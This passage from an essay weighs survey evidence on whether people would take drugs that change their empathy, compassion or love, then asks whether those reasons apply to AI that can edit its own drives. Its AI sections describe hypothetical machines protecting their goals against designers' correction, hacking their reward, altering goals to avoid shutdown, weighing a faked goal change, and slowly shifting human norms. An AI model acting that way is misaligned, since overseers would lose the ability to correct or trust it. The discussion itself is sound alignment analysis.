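But a trait can be central to someone without being worth keeping. People thought that curing a psychopath would change him more than removing empathy would change an ordinary person, yet hardly anyone would call that a reason not to cure him. So when people refuse a pill because it would change who they are, they probably also assume that who they are is fairly good. Experiments by the philosopher Kevin Tobia fit this reading. People are less likely to see someone as the same person after a moral decline than after an equally large moral improvement.

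Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in 2018 that this kind of research confuses becoming a different person with becoming less like one's old self. The objection seems fair to the pill experiment, because a scale from "the same person" to "completely different" measures likeness at least as well as identity. A woman who lost her compassion would still own her house and owe her debts. She might refuse the pill simply because she doesn't want to become so unlike herself, even if she doesn't believe it would replace her with somebody else.

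### Where compassion comes among people's wishes

Most people want to change something about themselves. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) asked 800 people to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. They also asked 958 people who knew the participants well to rate the participants' traits and say how much they wanted the participants to change each one. The participants wanted to change their honesty, compassion and fairness less than their anxiety, sociability and productiveness, even after the researchers accounted for how much of each trait participants already had.

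The friends and relatives had the same priorities, although they wanted less change overall. This is surprising if Douglas is right that other people gain most from someone's better motives. One would expect a wife to care more about her husband's honesty than about how much he gets done. Perhaps she thinks he is honest enough, or perhaps his anxiety makes her life harder.

Beautiful Minds' *Why is the Self-Help Industry so Self-Focused?* adds that only about 9 percent of people prioritized becoming more compassionate, and only 3 percent prioritized becoming more moral in general. People usually wanted to improve most where they rated themselves worst, but this tendency was weaker for moral traits. In *Motivations for taking the moral high ground*, an interview with her university, Washington University in St. Louis, Sun says that very introverted people usually want to become more comfortable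 in company, whereas people who admit that they aren't especially compassionate tend not to feel much need to change. This is some evidence that the bootstrapping problem exists outside philosophers' examples, though only in a mild form, since these were ordinary people rather than callous ones.

Two later studies seem at first to contradict this. In *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral*, Sun, Wilt and colleagues (2023) asked 1,818 people to describe one change that would make them more moral. Compassion was the most common answer, and participants talked more about doing good things than about giving up bad ones.

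The results are compatible because the studies asked different questions. Sun and Goodwin let moral traits compete with everything else a person might want to change, while the later studies asked only about moral changes. A man might most want to stop worrying, then to get more done at work, and then to be more patient with his ageing father. He would mention worrying if asked what he would like to change about himself, and his father if asked how he could be a better person. Both answers would be honest, but the second wouldn't show that he would act on it soon. PsyPost's *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral* notes the same limitation, that people described a change they were motivated to make, not one they were already trying to make.

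The best predictor of how much people wanted a moral change was how far they thought it would improve their own well-being. In one of the two studies, which had 952 participants, nearly half said they were most motivated to change for their own sake, and 16 percent for the sake of their immediate family. Smaller numbers mainly wanted to benefit friends, acquaintances or people in general. A person can want to be kinder for her own sake without being cynical, since kind people may have better friendships and quarrel less. But her wish then depends partly on believing that kindness benefits her, and it could weaken if she stopped believing that.

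*Moral Migration* asked about empathy directly and followed people for 15 weeks. Most of them wanted more empathic concern, which is close to compassion, and especially more perspective-taking, the habit of seeing things from another person's point of view. Bloom could approve of both wishes, because neither necessarily means wanting to share more of anyone's pain.

In a study described in *The unintended consequence of becoming an empathetic person* (Brooks, 2020), people who wanted to become more empathetic did so faster than those who didn't, and their moral views also became more liberal. William Chopik, a psychologist who worked on the study, says they may not have intended this. A conservative father who only wanted to understand his daughter better might have hesitated if he had known. The researchers didn't assign these wishes at random, so something else about the people who had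 them might explain both changes. Still, the study gives a reason to expect that editing a person's empathy would also affect their politics, even without chemical side effects.

### Why moral improvement comes last

*What's In It for Me?*, by Jonathan Berman and Jessie Sun, tests several explanations for this low priority using studies of almost a thousand people in Britain. People might think that moral traits are harder to change, or that they are moral enough already. They might avoid changing traits that affect many of their other traits, because that would change too much of who they are, or they might prefer to start with such traits so that the rest improve too. They might also expect other improvements to do more for their own well-being.

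Berman and Sun asked people to imagine themselves after changing one trait enough to make a noticeable difference to their daily lives. They also asked how a change in one trait would affect others. The results ruled out difficulty as an explanation for people's weaker interest in moral improvement, along with both explanations based on how much a trait affects the rest of the personality. That left two explanations, which were that people saw fewer deficiencies in their moral traits and that they expected moral improvement to do less for their well-being than other improvements would. People were most interested in traits that would help them achieve their goals, such as intelligence and efficiency, or make them happier from day to day, such as lower anxiety. They gave less weight to meaning in life, social connection and status.

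According to London Business School's *What's in it for me?*, the first study described morality as partly a matter of self-sacrifice. The researchers worried that this made people expect to lose by becoming more moral, so they left self-sacrifice out of the next study. They found that people believed moral improvement would make them better off, but not by as much as becoming more efficient or less anxious. Choosing moral improvement therefore has what economists call an opportunity cost, since the effort someone spends on learning to be more patient can't also go toward overcoming her anxiety.

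That distinction matters for edits. Changing a habit takes effort, so people have to choose which to work on, but someone who could change any trait at will could become both calmer and kinder. If she expected to gain even a little from more compassion, its low priority would no longer be a reason to leave it alone. She would hold back only if she believed she was already kind enough or feared something about the method itself.

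Identity had much more influence in the survey by Riis and colleagues than in this one. This is probably partly because Berman and Sun measured how much people thought one trait affected others, which isn't quite the same as how much a trait makes them who they are. The method of change matters too. A woman who becomes kinder by visiting her lonely neighbour every week can see the change as her own doing, but if a pill made her equally kind, she might wonder whether the kindness was really hers. So expected benefits may largely determine whether people want a change, while identity affects whether they will take a drug to get it.

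### Pills for bullies and for couples

People strongly prefer other methods to pills even when the aim is the same. Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public attitudes towards moral enhancement*, had 293 Americans read about a 13-year-old who bullies another pupil and could join a four-week programme to increase his empathy. Some read that he would take a daily pill based on the hormone oxytocin, and others that he would play a daily video game. The study described the two as equally safe and effective. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the pill 42 points lower than the game, and 45 points lower when the programme was compulsory. They were also 39 points less willing to take part themselves when the programme used the pill.

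About a third of the objections were that nobody should use drugs for this, because they are artificial or because nothing is medically wrong with the boy. Other people objected that the programme would treat symptoms and not causes, that it wouldn't work, or that people should try something else first. Many who read about the pill doubted that it was safe or effective, although the researchers had told them it was both. Answers about an imaginary drug therefore depend partly on what people think of drugs in general.

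Fear of becoming someone else was not among the most common objections, perhaps because the pill was meant to change the bully and respondents' own identities were not at risk. People were also more protective of their own families. Support for making a bully take the pill was about 13 points higher when he was somebody else's child. People were more willing to say that society would benefit if everyone had to take the pill than to say that they would take it themselves. Some voters might support compulsory moral enhancement, but they would probably want an exemption for themselves.

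People's attitudes to love drugs depend heavily on how the drug works. In Lantian and colleagues' survey about the "100% reliable" love pill, a man called Paul takes it because he no longer loves his partner Sophie as he once did. Buyukbabani and colleagues gave that story to some of their 288 British participants. Others read about a married couple with two children who had tried a retreat, talk therapy and romantic holidays before taking a pill twice in a month as part of couples counselling. Readers of this second story were more willing to have the treatment themselves and less inclined to ban it. They also expected the love to last longer, but not to be more intense.

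The two stories differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. People may have been sympathetic to the children, or to two partners deciding together. A third version is more informative because it keeps Paul's story and changes little except the description of the pill, which is now "fairly reliable" and whose effect depends partly on Paul's own mindset and motivation. People approved of his decision more and thought his love more authentic, although they didn't find the story any more realistic. They seem to have objected less to the drug itself than to the idea that his love would depend on it entirely.

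If the same is true of drugs that weaken love, Bonnie's case becomes harder to defend in public, because her drug could leave little to her own motivation. People might forgive this because she is in danger, but none of the three stories is about someone who wants to stop loving. All three involve a drug, so the survey doesn't show whether people would accept drug-assisted counselling as readily as counselling alone.

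### Whether people would weaken a social drive

These surveys mostly ask about strengthening a drive, and someone who doesn't want to become kinder may also not want to become less kind. In their experiment, Strohminger and Nichols asked how much a pill that removes empathy would change a person, but not whether anyone would take it.

Personality questionnaires come closer to asking whether people want to weaken their social drives. *Exploring Personality Goal Motives* describes one by Hudson and Roberts (2014) that covers the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists usually use to describe personality. For each description, people could say they wanted to be anything from "much less" to "much more" like it than they currently were. Most wanted more of every trait, including agreeableness, which covers warmth, trust and consideration for others. W. W. Norton's *Personality Change* reports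 that the trait most people wanted to change was neuroticism, the tendency to anxiety and low mood, and that fewer wanted to change their agreeableness. But agreeableness is a broad trait, and a woman who wants to be warmer in general may also want to feel less guilty about refusing her brother another loan.

Anger is the clearest exception. Sun and Goodwin found that the wish to be less angry was among the strongest, along with the wishes to be less anxious and less depressed. But anger is often unpleasant for the angry person as well as for others, so people have both selfish and moral reasons to want less of it. Their wish to be less angry is therefore a poor guide to what they would do with sympathy or love.

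Some of the reasons people give for not becoming kinder would also protect the kindness they have better than others. A woman who refuses a pill because it would change who she is should refuse one that weakens her compassion for the same reason, and probably more firmly, if Tobia's results apply to how people see themselves. A man who refuses because he is already kind enough might accept slightly less compassion, as long as he still considered himself decent. Berman says people think it very bad to fall below a certain moral level but feel no obligation to be above it. The man might even accept a loss more than once, since each small loss could lower the level he considers decent.

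People who judge a change by how it affects their happiness have the weakest reason to refuse one that would weaken their social drives. They would strengthen compassion if it made them happier, but they might also weaken whatever makes them miserable, such as guilt or the distress of watching someone suffer. Most of them believe that kindness is good for them, so for now they have a reason to keep it, but someone who spends years caring for a parent with dementia could easily come to believe the opposite.

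People might not act as they say they would. Answering a question about an imaginary pill has no consequences, and Specker and colleagues paid their participants 50 cents each. People may also say they would improve their compassion because it sounds good, or decline a kindness pill because accepting it would mean admitting that they need one. The Swedish men who asked for another injection had lived with their unwanted desires for years and had felt the drug's effects, whereas a healthy student answering a survey about empathy has experienced neither the problem nor the drug. A nurse with a free afternoon might sincerely say that she would never want to feel less for her patients, yet take a pill that had that effect in the worst week of an epidemic.

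## Whether the human reasons carry over to AI that can edit itself

The nurse answers differently on her free afternoon than in the worst week of the epidemic because a different motive determines her choice. So to guess what an AI would do if it could edit its own drives, we have to ask which of its motives would determine its choice.

### Four sources of reasons

People have four kinds of motive for an edit. The first is a different social drive, as when a father takes something for his temper because he loves the children he shouts at. The second is a goal unrelated to anyone else's good, like the salesman's wish to earn more. The third is relief from suffering, which is mostly what Lantoine wanted. The fourth is outside pressure, as when a prisoner agrees to an edit in the hope of parole.

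The father edits his temper out of a social motive, his love for his children, and he will still have that love when he considers the next edit. It also gives him a reason to stop, because he would give up the drug if it made him indifferent to them. The salesman has no such limit. Once he has dulled his pity for customers to make more money, he might dull his loyalty to his colleagues for the same reason, and he would have less sympathy left to make him hesitate. He might keep the wish to be liked, but only because it helps him sell.

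Wanting to suffer less can be a reason to remove any social drive that hurts, including compassion. We don't know whether a machine could suffer. But it could have much the same reason to edit itself if it was built to act to reduce some internal signal and other people's distress triggered that signal.

Outside pressure can push in any direction, depending on who applies it. A court might demand less aggression, while an army might demand less guilt. Real cases are often mixed. The woman on the internet forum wants relief, but she also wants to love someone new, which is a social motive.

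### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented to show how the reasoning works. A mother has left a violent partner. When she is calm, her attachment to him has a weight of 5, her care for her child 4, and her wish to be safe 3. She scores an option by adding the weights of the motives it serves and subtracting the weights of those it goes against. Going back would serve her attachment and go against the other two motives, so it scores 5 − 4 − 3 = −2, and she resolves to stay away. But when she is near him, her attachment rises to 20, so going back scores 20 − 4 − 3 = 13, and she returns.

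She knows this about herself, so in a calm moment she considers an edit. A selective edit would end only her attachment to the partner, and scores −5 + 4 + 3 = 2. A general edit would also end her bond with her child, and scores −5 − 4 + 3 = −6. The general edit is worse than going back, which she scores at −2, so she would choose the selective edit if it existed and otherwise leave herself as she is. Suppose the partner then becomes more dangerous and her wish to be safe rises to 12.

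| Option, judged calmly | Safety weighs 3 | Safety weighs 12 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Going back | −2 | −11 |
| Selective edit | +2 | +11 |
| General edit | −6 | +3 |

She still prefers the selective edit. But if no finer tool exists, she now accepts the general one and loses her bond with her child, even though she cared about the child as much as ever when she decided. She can't rely on willpower, because going back would still score 20 − 4 − 12 = 4 when she is near the partner. With these weights, the general edit beats going back whenever safety weighs more than 5, but she can resist him unaided only if it weighs more than 16. If safety weighs between 5 and 16, a loving mother could have good reason to give up her love for her child.

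Her decision also depends on when she makes it. When she is near the partner, even the selective edit scores −20 + 4 + 3 = −13, so she would refuse it. The state she is in when she gets the chance to edit can determine the outcome for all her other states, which is why Long's idea of precommitment matters for any mind whose drives vary in strength.

The sums leave out a good deal. In them, ending the bond harms her care exactly as much as exposing the child to the partner does, although a child might be far better or far worse off with a safe, indifferent mother. Many parents would also refuse to include the bond in a sum. A machine designed to maximise a total would include it unless its designers built it to refuse.

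### Why an agent with one goal would protect it

Most theoretical work on self-editing machines concerns something simpler than this mother. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless something explicitly counteracts them. He calls these tendencies drives, although they are closer to strategies a system would work out from its goals. He expects almost all systems to have a drive to protect their utility functions, the rules by which they score outcomes, from modification.

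Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) illustrate the reason in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* with a machine that wants only to make paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. Because it still wants paperclips when it makes the choice, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and keeping its current goal would almost certainly produce more.

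In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this argument holds. They imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score of 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future, and they compare three ways it could do so.

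A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. Suppose it gives the score at each step nine tenths the weight of the score one step earlier. Using the bug then earns it 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and no way of playing chess can beat that. In general the total is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, here 0.9. The agent therefore has every reason to use the bug, and afterwards it may care only about surviving to enjoy its score.

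An "ignorant" agent judges by its present utility function but fails to foresee that a changed self would act differently. It is indifferent to editing itself, so it might do itself serious damage by accident. A "realistic" agent also judges by its present utility function, but it predicts what its changed self would do. It sees that a self with a guaranteed score would stop trying to win, so it leaves the bug alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing the best actions by its original goal, every later version of it will too.

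People can reason in all of these ways. Brett took the anti-love pill in anger and will be content afterwards. Someone who counted that contentment in the pill's favour would be reasoning like the hedonistic agent. The patients who took antidepressants without knowing that they might come to care less about their families were like the ignorant agent. A kind woman who refuses to become less kind, on the grounds that other people would suffer, is reasoning like the realistic agent.

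The proof assumes that the agent knows what each edit would do, which no patient knows about a drug. It doesn't rule out tampering with the chess program to make it report false wins. It also applies to bad goals as well as good ones, and Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its goal.

### What changes when there are several drives

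Having several drives doesn't by itself defeat the argument. If their weights never changed, we could treat the weighted total as one goal, and a realistic agent would protect it. The mother is different because her weights depend on where she is. She would remove her attachment to the partner when she is calm, but near him she might prefer to remove her fear. If she judges by her present goals, she can therefore reach conflicting answers about what to remove.

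Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the research organisation Astera, thinks a strong drive is unlikely to get rid of a weaker one that competes with it for time. He gives the example of an agent whose satisfaction is the sum of the logarithms of what it gets from two goals. If it has ten hours to divide, five hours on each scores 1.61 + 1.61 = 3.22, nine hours and one hour scores 2.20, and spending nothing on one goal is infinitely bad. Such an agent would keep both goals, because the more it has of one, the less it gains from adding to it. Whether a real machine's drives would combine like this depends on its designers, and perhaps partly on luck.

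Kaj Sotala, who has written about building AI that values what other people want, raised a related objection in an online exchange with Byrnes. He was responding to the idea of picking out a single concept, such as not killing everyone, and making a finished machine value it. He warned that the new motive would conflict with the machine's existing ones, giving the machine an incentive to edit it away or find a way around it.

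This seems right about a ruthless machine that acquires a little kindness late. The machine would see the kindness as an obstacle to its older goals, much as Smith's racial aversion is an obstacle to following his conscience. It is less clearly right about a machine that has had sympathy from the beginning of its training, because its other goals would have developed alongside the sympathy and partly out of it. Even kindness added late might survive if it were strong enough, because it would also affect the machine's decision about whether to keep it. Sotala's remark is a good reason to put social drives in early, though it doesn't show that early ones would last.

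### Changing goals under pressure

Even an agent with one goal may have reason to change it when others can see what it wants. Omohundro acknowledged this, and Miller and colleagues quote his example of an agent that adds a desire for revenge to its goals and shows the change to an opponent, who then decides not to attack.

They illustrate the point with a story about the paperclip machine. Its programmers become afraid of it and may switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but it realises that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and that they probably know this. So it changes its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what its programmers want. Later it gives a third of the weight to humanity in general, because people it didn't care about might also switch it off. Both changes are good decisions by its original standard, because it can't make paperclips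 if it is switched off.

This resembles the position of Sally, the fisherman who would gain from becoming good as long as Sam could see her motives. Miller and colleagues think an AI would usually change its goals only if it cares how others treat it and others can at least partly observe those goals. The machine in the story considers pretending to change but decides against it because it would probably get caught, though a cleverer machine might take the risk.

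Pressure from others could also remove social drives. A machine far more powerful than everyone around it would not need to change for their sake, but where many similar machines compete and a small disadvantage is fatal, Miller and colleagues expect each to give up almost all of its original goals for ones that help it survive. In their story, the survivors end up with a little concern for each other's aims because it makes them easier to trust. But if kindness made a machine easy to exploit, the same competition would work against it, as it did for Jack when Jim could see that he was good.

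### Byrnes's proposal

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) would deliberately build some human social drives into a brain-like AGI. He imagines that a team has worked out how the human cortex produces intelligence and has built a machine that works the same way. The machine is already powerful, and it lies and cheats without caring what happens to anyone. Other teams are probably no more than a year or two behind. The programmers ask him what to put in the reward function, the code that determines what the machine finds rewarding. He starts from people's innate drives because he thinks they play the same role in the brain and sometimes lead to compassion and honesty.

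Byrnes would use two of them, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about you, so you enjoy being liked and dislike being blamed. People also imagine what those they admire would think of them, and Byrnes believes that pride and a stable self-image come from this, even when nobody is watching.

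In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes traces both rewards to a single, still hypothetical brain circuit that treats each person as a friend or an enemy. With enemies the rewards reverse, so we enjoy their suffering (Schadenfreude Reward) and want to pick fights with them (Provocation Reward). Byrnes would leave out both reversed rewards by making the machine treat everyone as a friend. Harris worried that a drug against violence might also remove the rage a mother needs to defend her child. Byrnes thinks a machine without spite could still fight bullies, by planning and out of sympathy for their victims. But he suspects that the circuit works partly by briefly simulating what other people feel, so leaving out a major emotion might disrupt it. The machine might then need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

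He also sees little use for love, lust, loneliness, play or the wish to be feared. Attachment, the subject of most of the debate about love drugs, would therefore be missing from the start. Such a machine would never be in Bonnie's position, but it might lack something that protects sympathy. *Social drives 1* points out that sympathy gives people a reason to avoid those who suffer. Helping a friend ends the unpleasant feeling, but so does looking away, or deciding that the friend is fine, doesn't matter much or deserves to suffer. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep paying attention. He thinks anxiety sometimes forces them to, and that Approval Reward makes it pleasant to see oneself as compassionate. He offers love as another possible explanation.

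A self-editing machine could also avoid the unpleasantness by turning Sympathy Reward down. If Byrnes is right about people, preventing this would depend heavily on Approval Reward. He also relies on Approval Reward to keep sympathy from going too far. A powerful machine motivated only by sympathy might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, because they would feel wonderful. Approval Reward should make it care about what people want for themselves.

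Byrnes argues elsewhere that people mostly endorse whichever of their desires would impress the people they admire. This would explain why people, unlike a machine built to maximize paperclips, are fairly relaxed about their goals changing over the years. It also means that Approval Reward gives no general reason to keep one's present drives. A machine with Approval Reward would keep its kindness if it admired people who value kindness, but might accept an edit that removed it if it came to admire people who despise kindness.

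So it matters how such a machine comes to take pride in one thing and not another. Byrnes illustrates two routes with Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob might take up wine because his friends admire connoisseurs, or he might love wine first, come to admire others who love it, and then take pride in being like them. Byrnes prefers the second route for a machine. A machine that wanted a person's approval would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because the person's reactions depend on how the machine comes across. But a machine that hated being confused and loved working things out might come to take real pride in honesty.

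The same difference would affect which edits a machine accepted. A machine that was proud of being kind would object to losing its kindness, while one that was proud of seeming kind could remove it, keep acting kind, and lose nothing it valued. But Byrnes explains how pride in being good develops mainly for honesty, and he admits he is hazy about the details. For compassion, he only briefly suggests that people learn how good it is to have compassionate friends and come to take pride in being compassionate themselves.

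### Whether goals about outcomes would wear down pride

With both rewards, the machine would have goals about outcomes, such as making people happy, and would also take pride in acting honestly and kindly. Byrnes isn't sure that the pride would last, so in his 2026 notes he writes out an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist thinks the machine's goals about outcomes will eventually override its desire to follow norms. Suppose it wants a universe full of bliss and also wants to follow society's norms. Without breaking any norm, it could influence the norms a little at a time, perhaps without meaning to, until they permitted what it wanted. Pride in following norms seems too vague to stop this, especially when that pride depends on human opinions that the machine can influence.

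The optimist replies that pride doesn't have to be short-sighted. A machine that cared about being honest and kind would notice that it was gradually shifting everyone's judgement, and would disapprove. The pessimist points out that human culture has changed a great deal, though hardly anyone intended it. The optimist answers that nobody is in charge of human culture, whereas a single very capable machine could look ahead.

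The pessimist then says the optimist is being inconsistent, having first argued that pride would make the machine safe because pride isn't about outcomes, and now expecting the machine to care about the distant future. The optimist replies that a person can care about the story of her whole life, which can include both treating people well today and helping to bring about a good future. The pessimist grants that this sounds nice, but says that the two will sometimes conflict, and that the machine may then care more about the present.

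The optimist also argues that there should be a strength at which Sympathy Reward matters without overriding everything else. If it is extremely strong, the machine will pursue bliss ruthlessly, and if it is extremely weak, it will have no effect. The pessimist more or less accepts this but notes that nobody knows the right setting. Byrnes concludes that the problem isn't impossible to solve in principle, but that it could well occur in practice.

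The argument from strength is weaker than Byrnes allows. Sympathy might have to be quite strong before it changed the machine's behavior, and by then it might already overwhelm pride, which would leave no good setting in between. The optimist's point about foresight is better, but it works only if the machine considers where a whole series of changes is leading. Each step could look harmless, as it might to the man who accepts slightly less compassion several times because he still thinks of himself as decent.

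### Keeping values without freezing them

A designer might try to stop this by making certain values permanent. In section 7.1 of the notes, Byrnes explains why he is reluctant to do so. Without a locked-in value, such as the belief that torture is bad, we can't predict what the machine will want after its technology and understanding have changed radically. But locking in a value prevents the machine from growing morally, and the value may become brittle. A rule against torture, for instance, might not apply sensibly to kinds of minds that nobody had thought of when writing it.

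He describes a similar dilemma in training a machine whose sense of what is good comes from a stream of labelled examples. If it keeps learning from them, new inventions will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what its designers meant. If it stops, its old reactions will lose their meaning as its picture of the world changes.

Byrnes finds all these options hard to accept, but notes that people face the same dilemmas without any AI. He leans towards leaving the machine's values open and letting it keep learning, as people do, and trusting it to use foresight to keep what matters to it. One reader similarly suggested a machine that predicts where a whole course of self-modification will lead before it takes the first step. It could then reject an edit that would eventually lead it to accept torture.

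That is sensible, but it relies on the machine's present values being good enough to judge by. In a footnote, Byrnes says he thinks his designs, if they work at all, would survive the machine's power to modify itself, but that he hasn't considered this very carefully. That is a large gap, because the proposal depends on the designs surviving.

### Where the comparison with people fails

A machine could probably edit itself much more precisely than any drug can alter a person. Most drugs that alter a social drive also affect something else, and the mother in the invented example accepts a general edit only because no more precise one is available. A machine would be less likely to lose one drive while trying to remove another. But it would also have less to fear from an edit, and the expected harm from a change is one of the things that now hold people back.

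Precision may be harder than it sounds, though. Byrnes expects the concepts that matter, such as a particular person's distress, to form inside the trained system, where somebody would have to find and label them. The reward is also different from the desires the system learns from it. According to *Social drives 1*, a learned desire lasts only as long as it predicts reward. A machine that deleted its Sympathy Reward might therefore still care about people at first but soon stop.

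During that short time, it could still want to undo the edit. A machine could also keep a backup of its old self, which no patient can do. But somebody has to want to restore the backup, so Long's worry about drugs that remove the wish to go back applies here too. The machine could schedule its old drives to return automatically, as they do when a drug wears off, but after the edit it might cancel their return. In the story by Miller and colleagues, the altered machine searches itself for any hidden mechanism that would bring back its old goal, because by then it dreads becoming a paperclip maximiser again.

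Copying might help more, because a machine could edit a copy of itself, watch how the copy behaved for a year, and ask whether it wanted to change back. The original would still have its old drives and could compare the copy with itself. No person can do this, and it would remove much of the difficulty of relying on an edited mind to judge its own edits. But copies could also compete. If the less compassionate ones got more work done and people made more of them as a result, compassion could become rare among such machines without any of them deciding to give it up.

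People also change their drives while living among others who can notice, object or leave, but a very powerful machine might have nobody like that around it. Byrnes has his pessimist and optimist argue about this too. He says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. The pessimist thinks a machine that could never be caught would lose this restraint. The optimist answers that Byrnes worries about being caught even by people who wouldn't mind the lie, and hardly minds annoying people when he is sure he is right, so he must really care about being honest. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive a huge difference in power, but only if the designers get the setup right.

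The human evidence can't settle this, because nobody in the trials or surveys had that much power. Clark proposed drugging powerful leaders on the assumption that power makes people dangerous. The optimist thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power, but Lee still had to deal with other people.

A machine also might not share the culture in which people learn what to be proud of. People who say in surveys that kindness is central to who they are have spent years among others who praise it. Human drives develop in a human body, at human speed, among families and friends. Byrnes warns that the same drives might produce different behaviour in a machine, which might learn about people from online videos and conversations with its trainers.

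Finally, people are born with their drives, while designers would choose a machine's. Byrnes would leave out spite and have the machine care about people directly, and about animals only as far as people want it to. If such a machine later refused to give up its sympathy, we would learn something about how well its designers had chosen, but not much about whether minds in general keep their social drives. Designers are also better placed than the machine to deal with the bootstrapping problem. A ruthless machine has little reason to add compassion to itself, but its programmers can add it while they still control the code.

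### Asking AI models what they would change

Asking existing AI models whether they would keep their social drives would prove very little. A language model learns mostly from human writing. If it answered that it would like a better memory but wouldn't change its kindness, it could be repeating what people tend to say about themselves, as they did in the survey of 19 traits. Developers also train their models to describe themselves in certain ways, so the answer might reflect what the company wants customers to hear.

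The wording of the question could matter too. A slogan about enabling one's true self changed which drugs people wanted, and a model might answer differently if asked about "removing a bias" rather than "losing a feeling", even if both phrases described the same edit. The model also usually can't make the edit, so its answer usually has no consequences.

Researchers could get better evidence by giving the choice real effects. They could let a model choose between two sets of training examples, one likely to make it more sympathetic and the other less so, then train it on the set it chose and ask it whether to undo the change. They would have to repeat this with different wordings, and with models not trained to give a particular answer. Even then, the result might not apply to a brain-like AGI, which Byrnes expects to get its motives from a reward function rather than mainly from imitating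 people.
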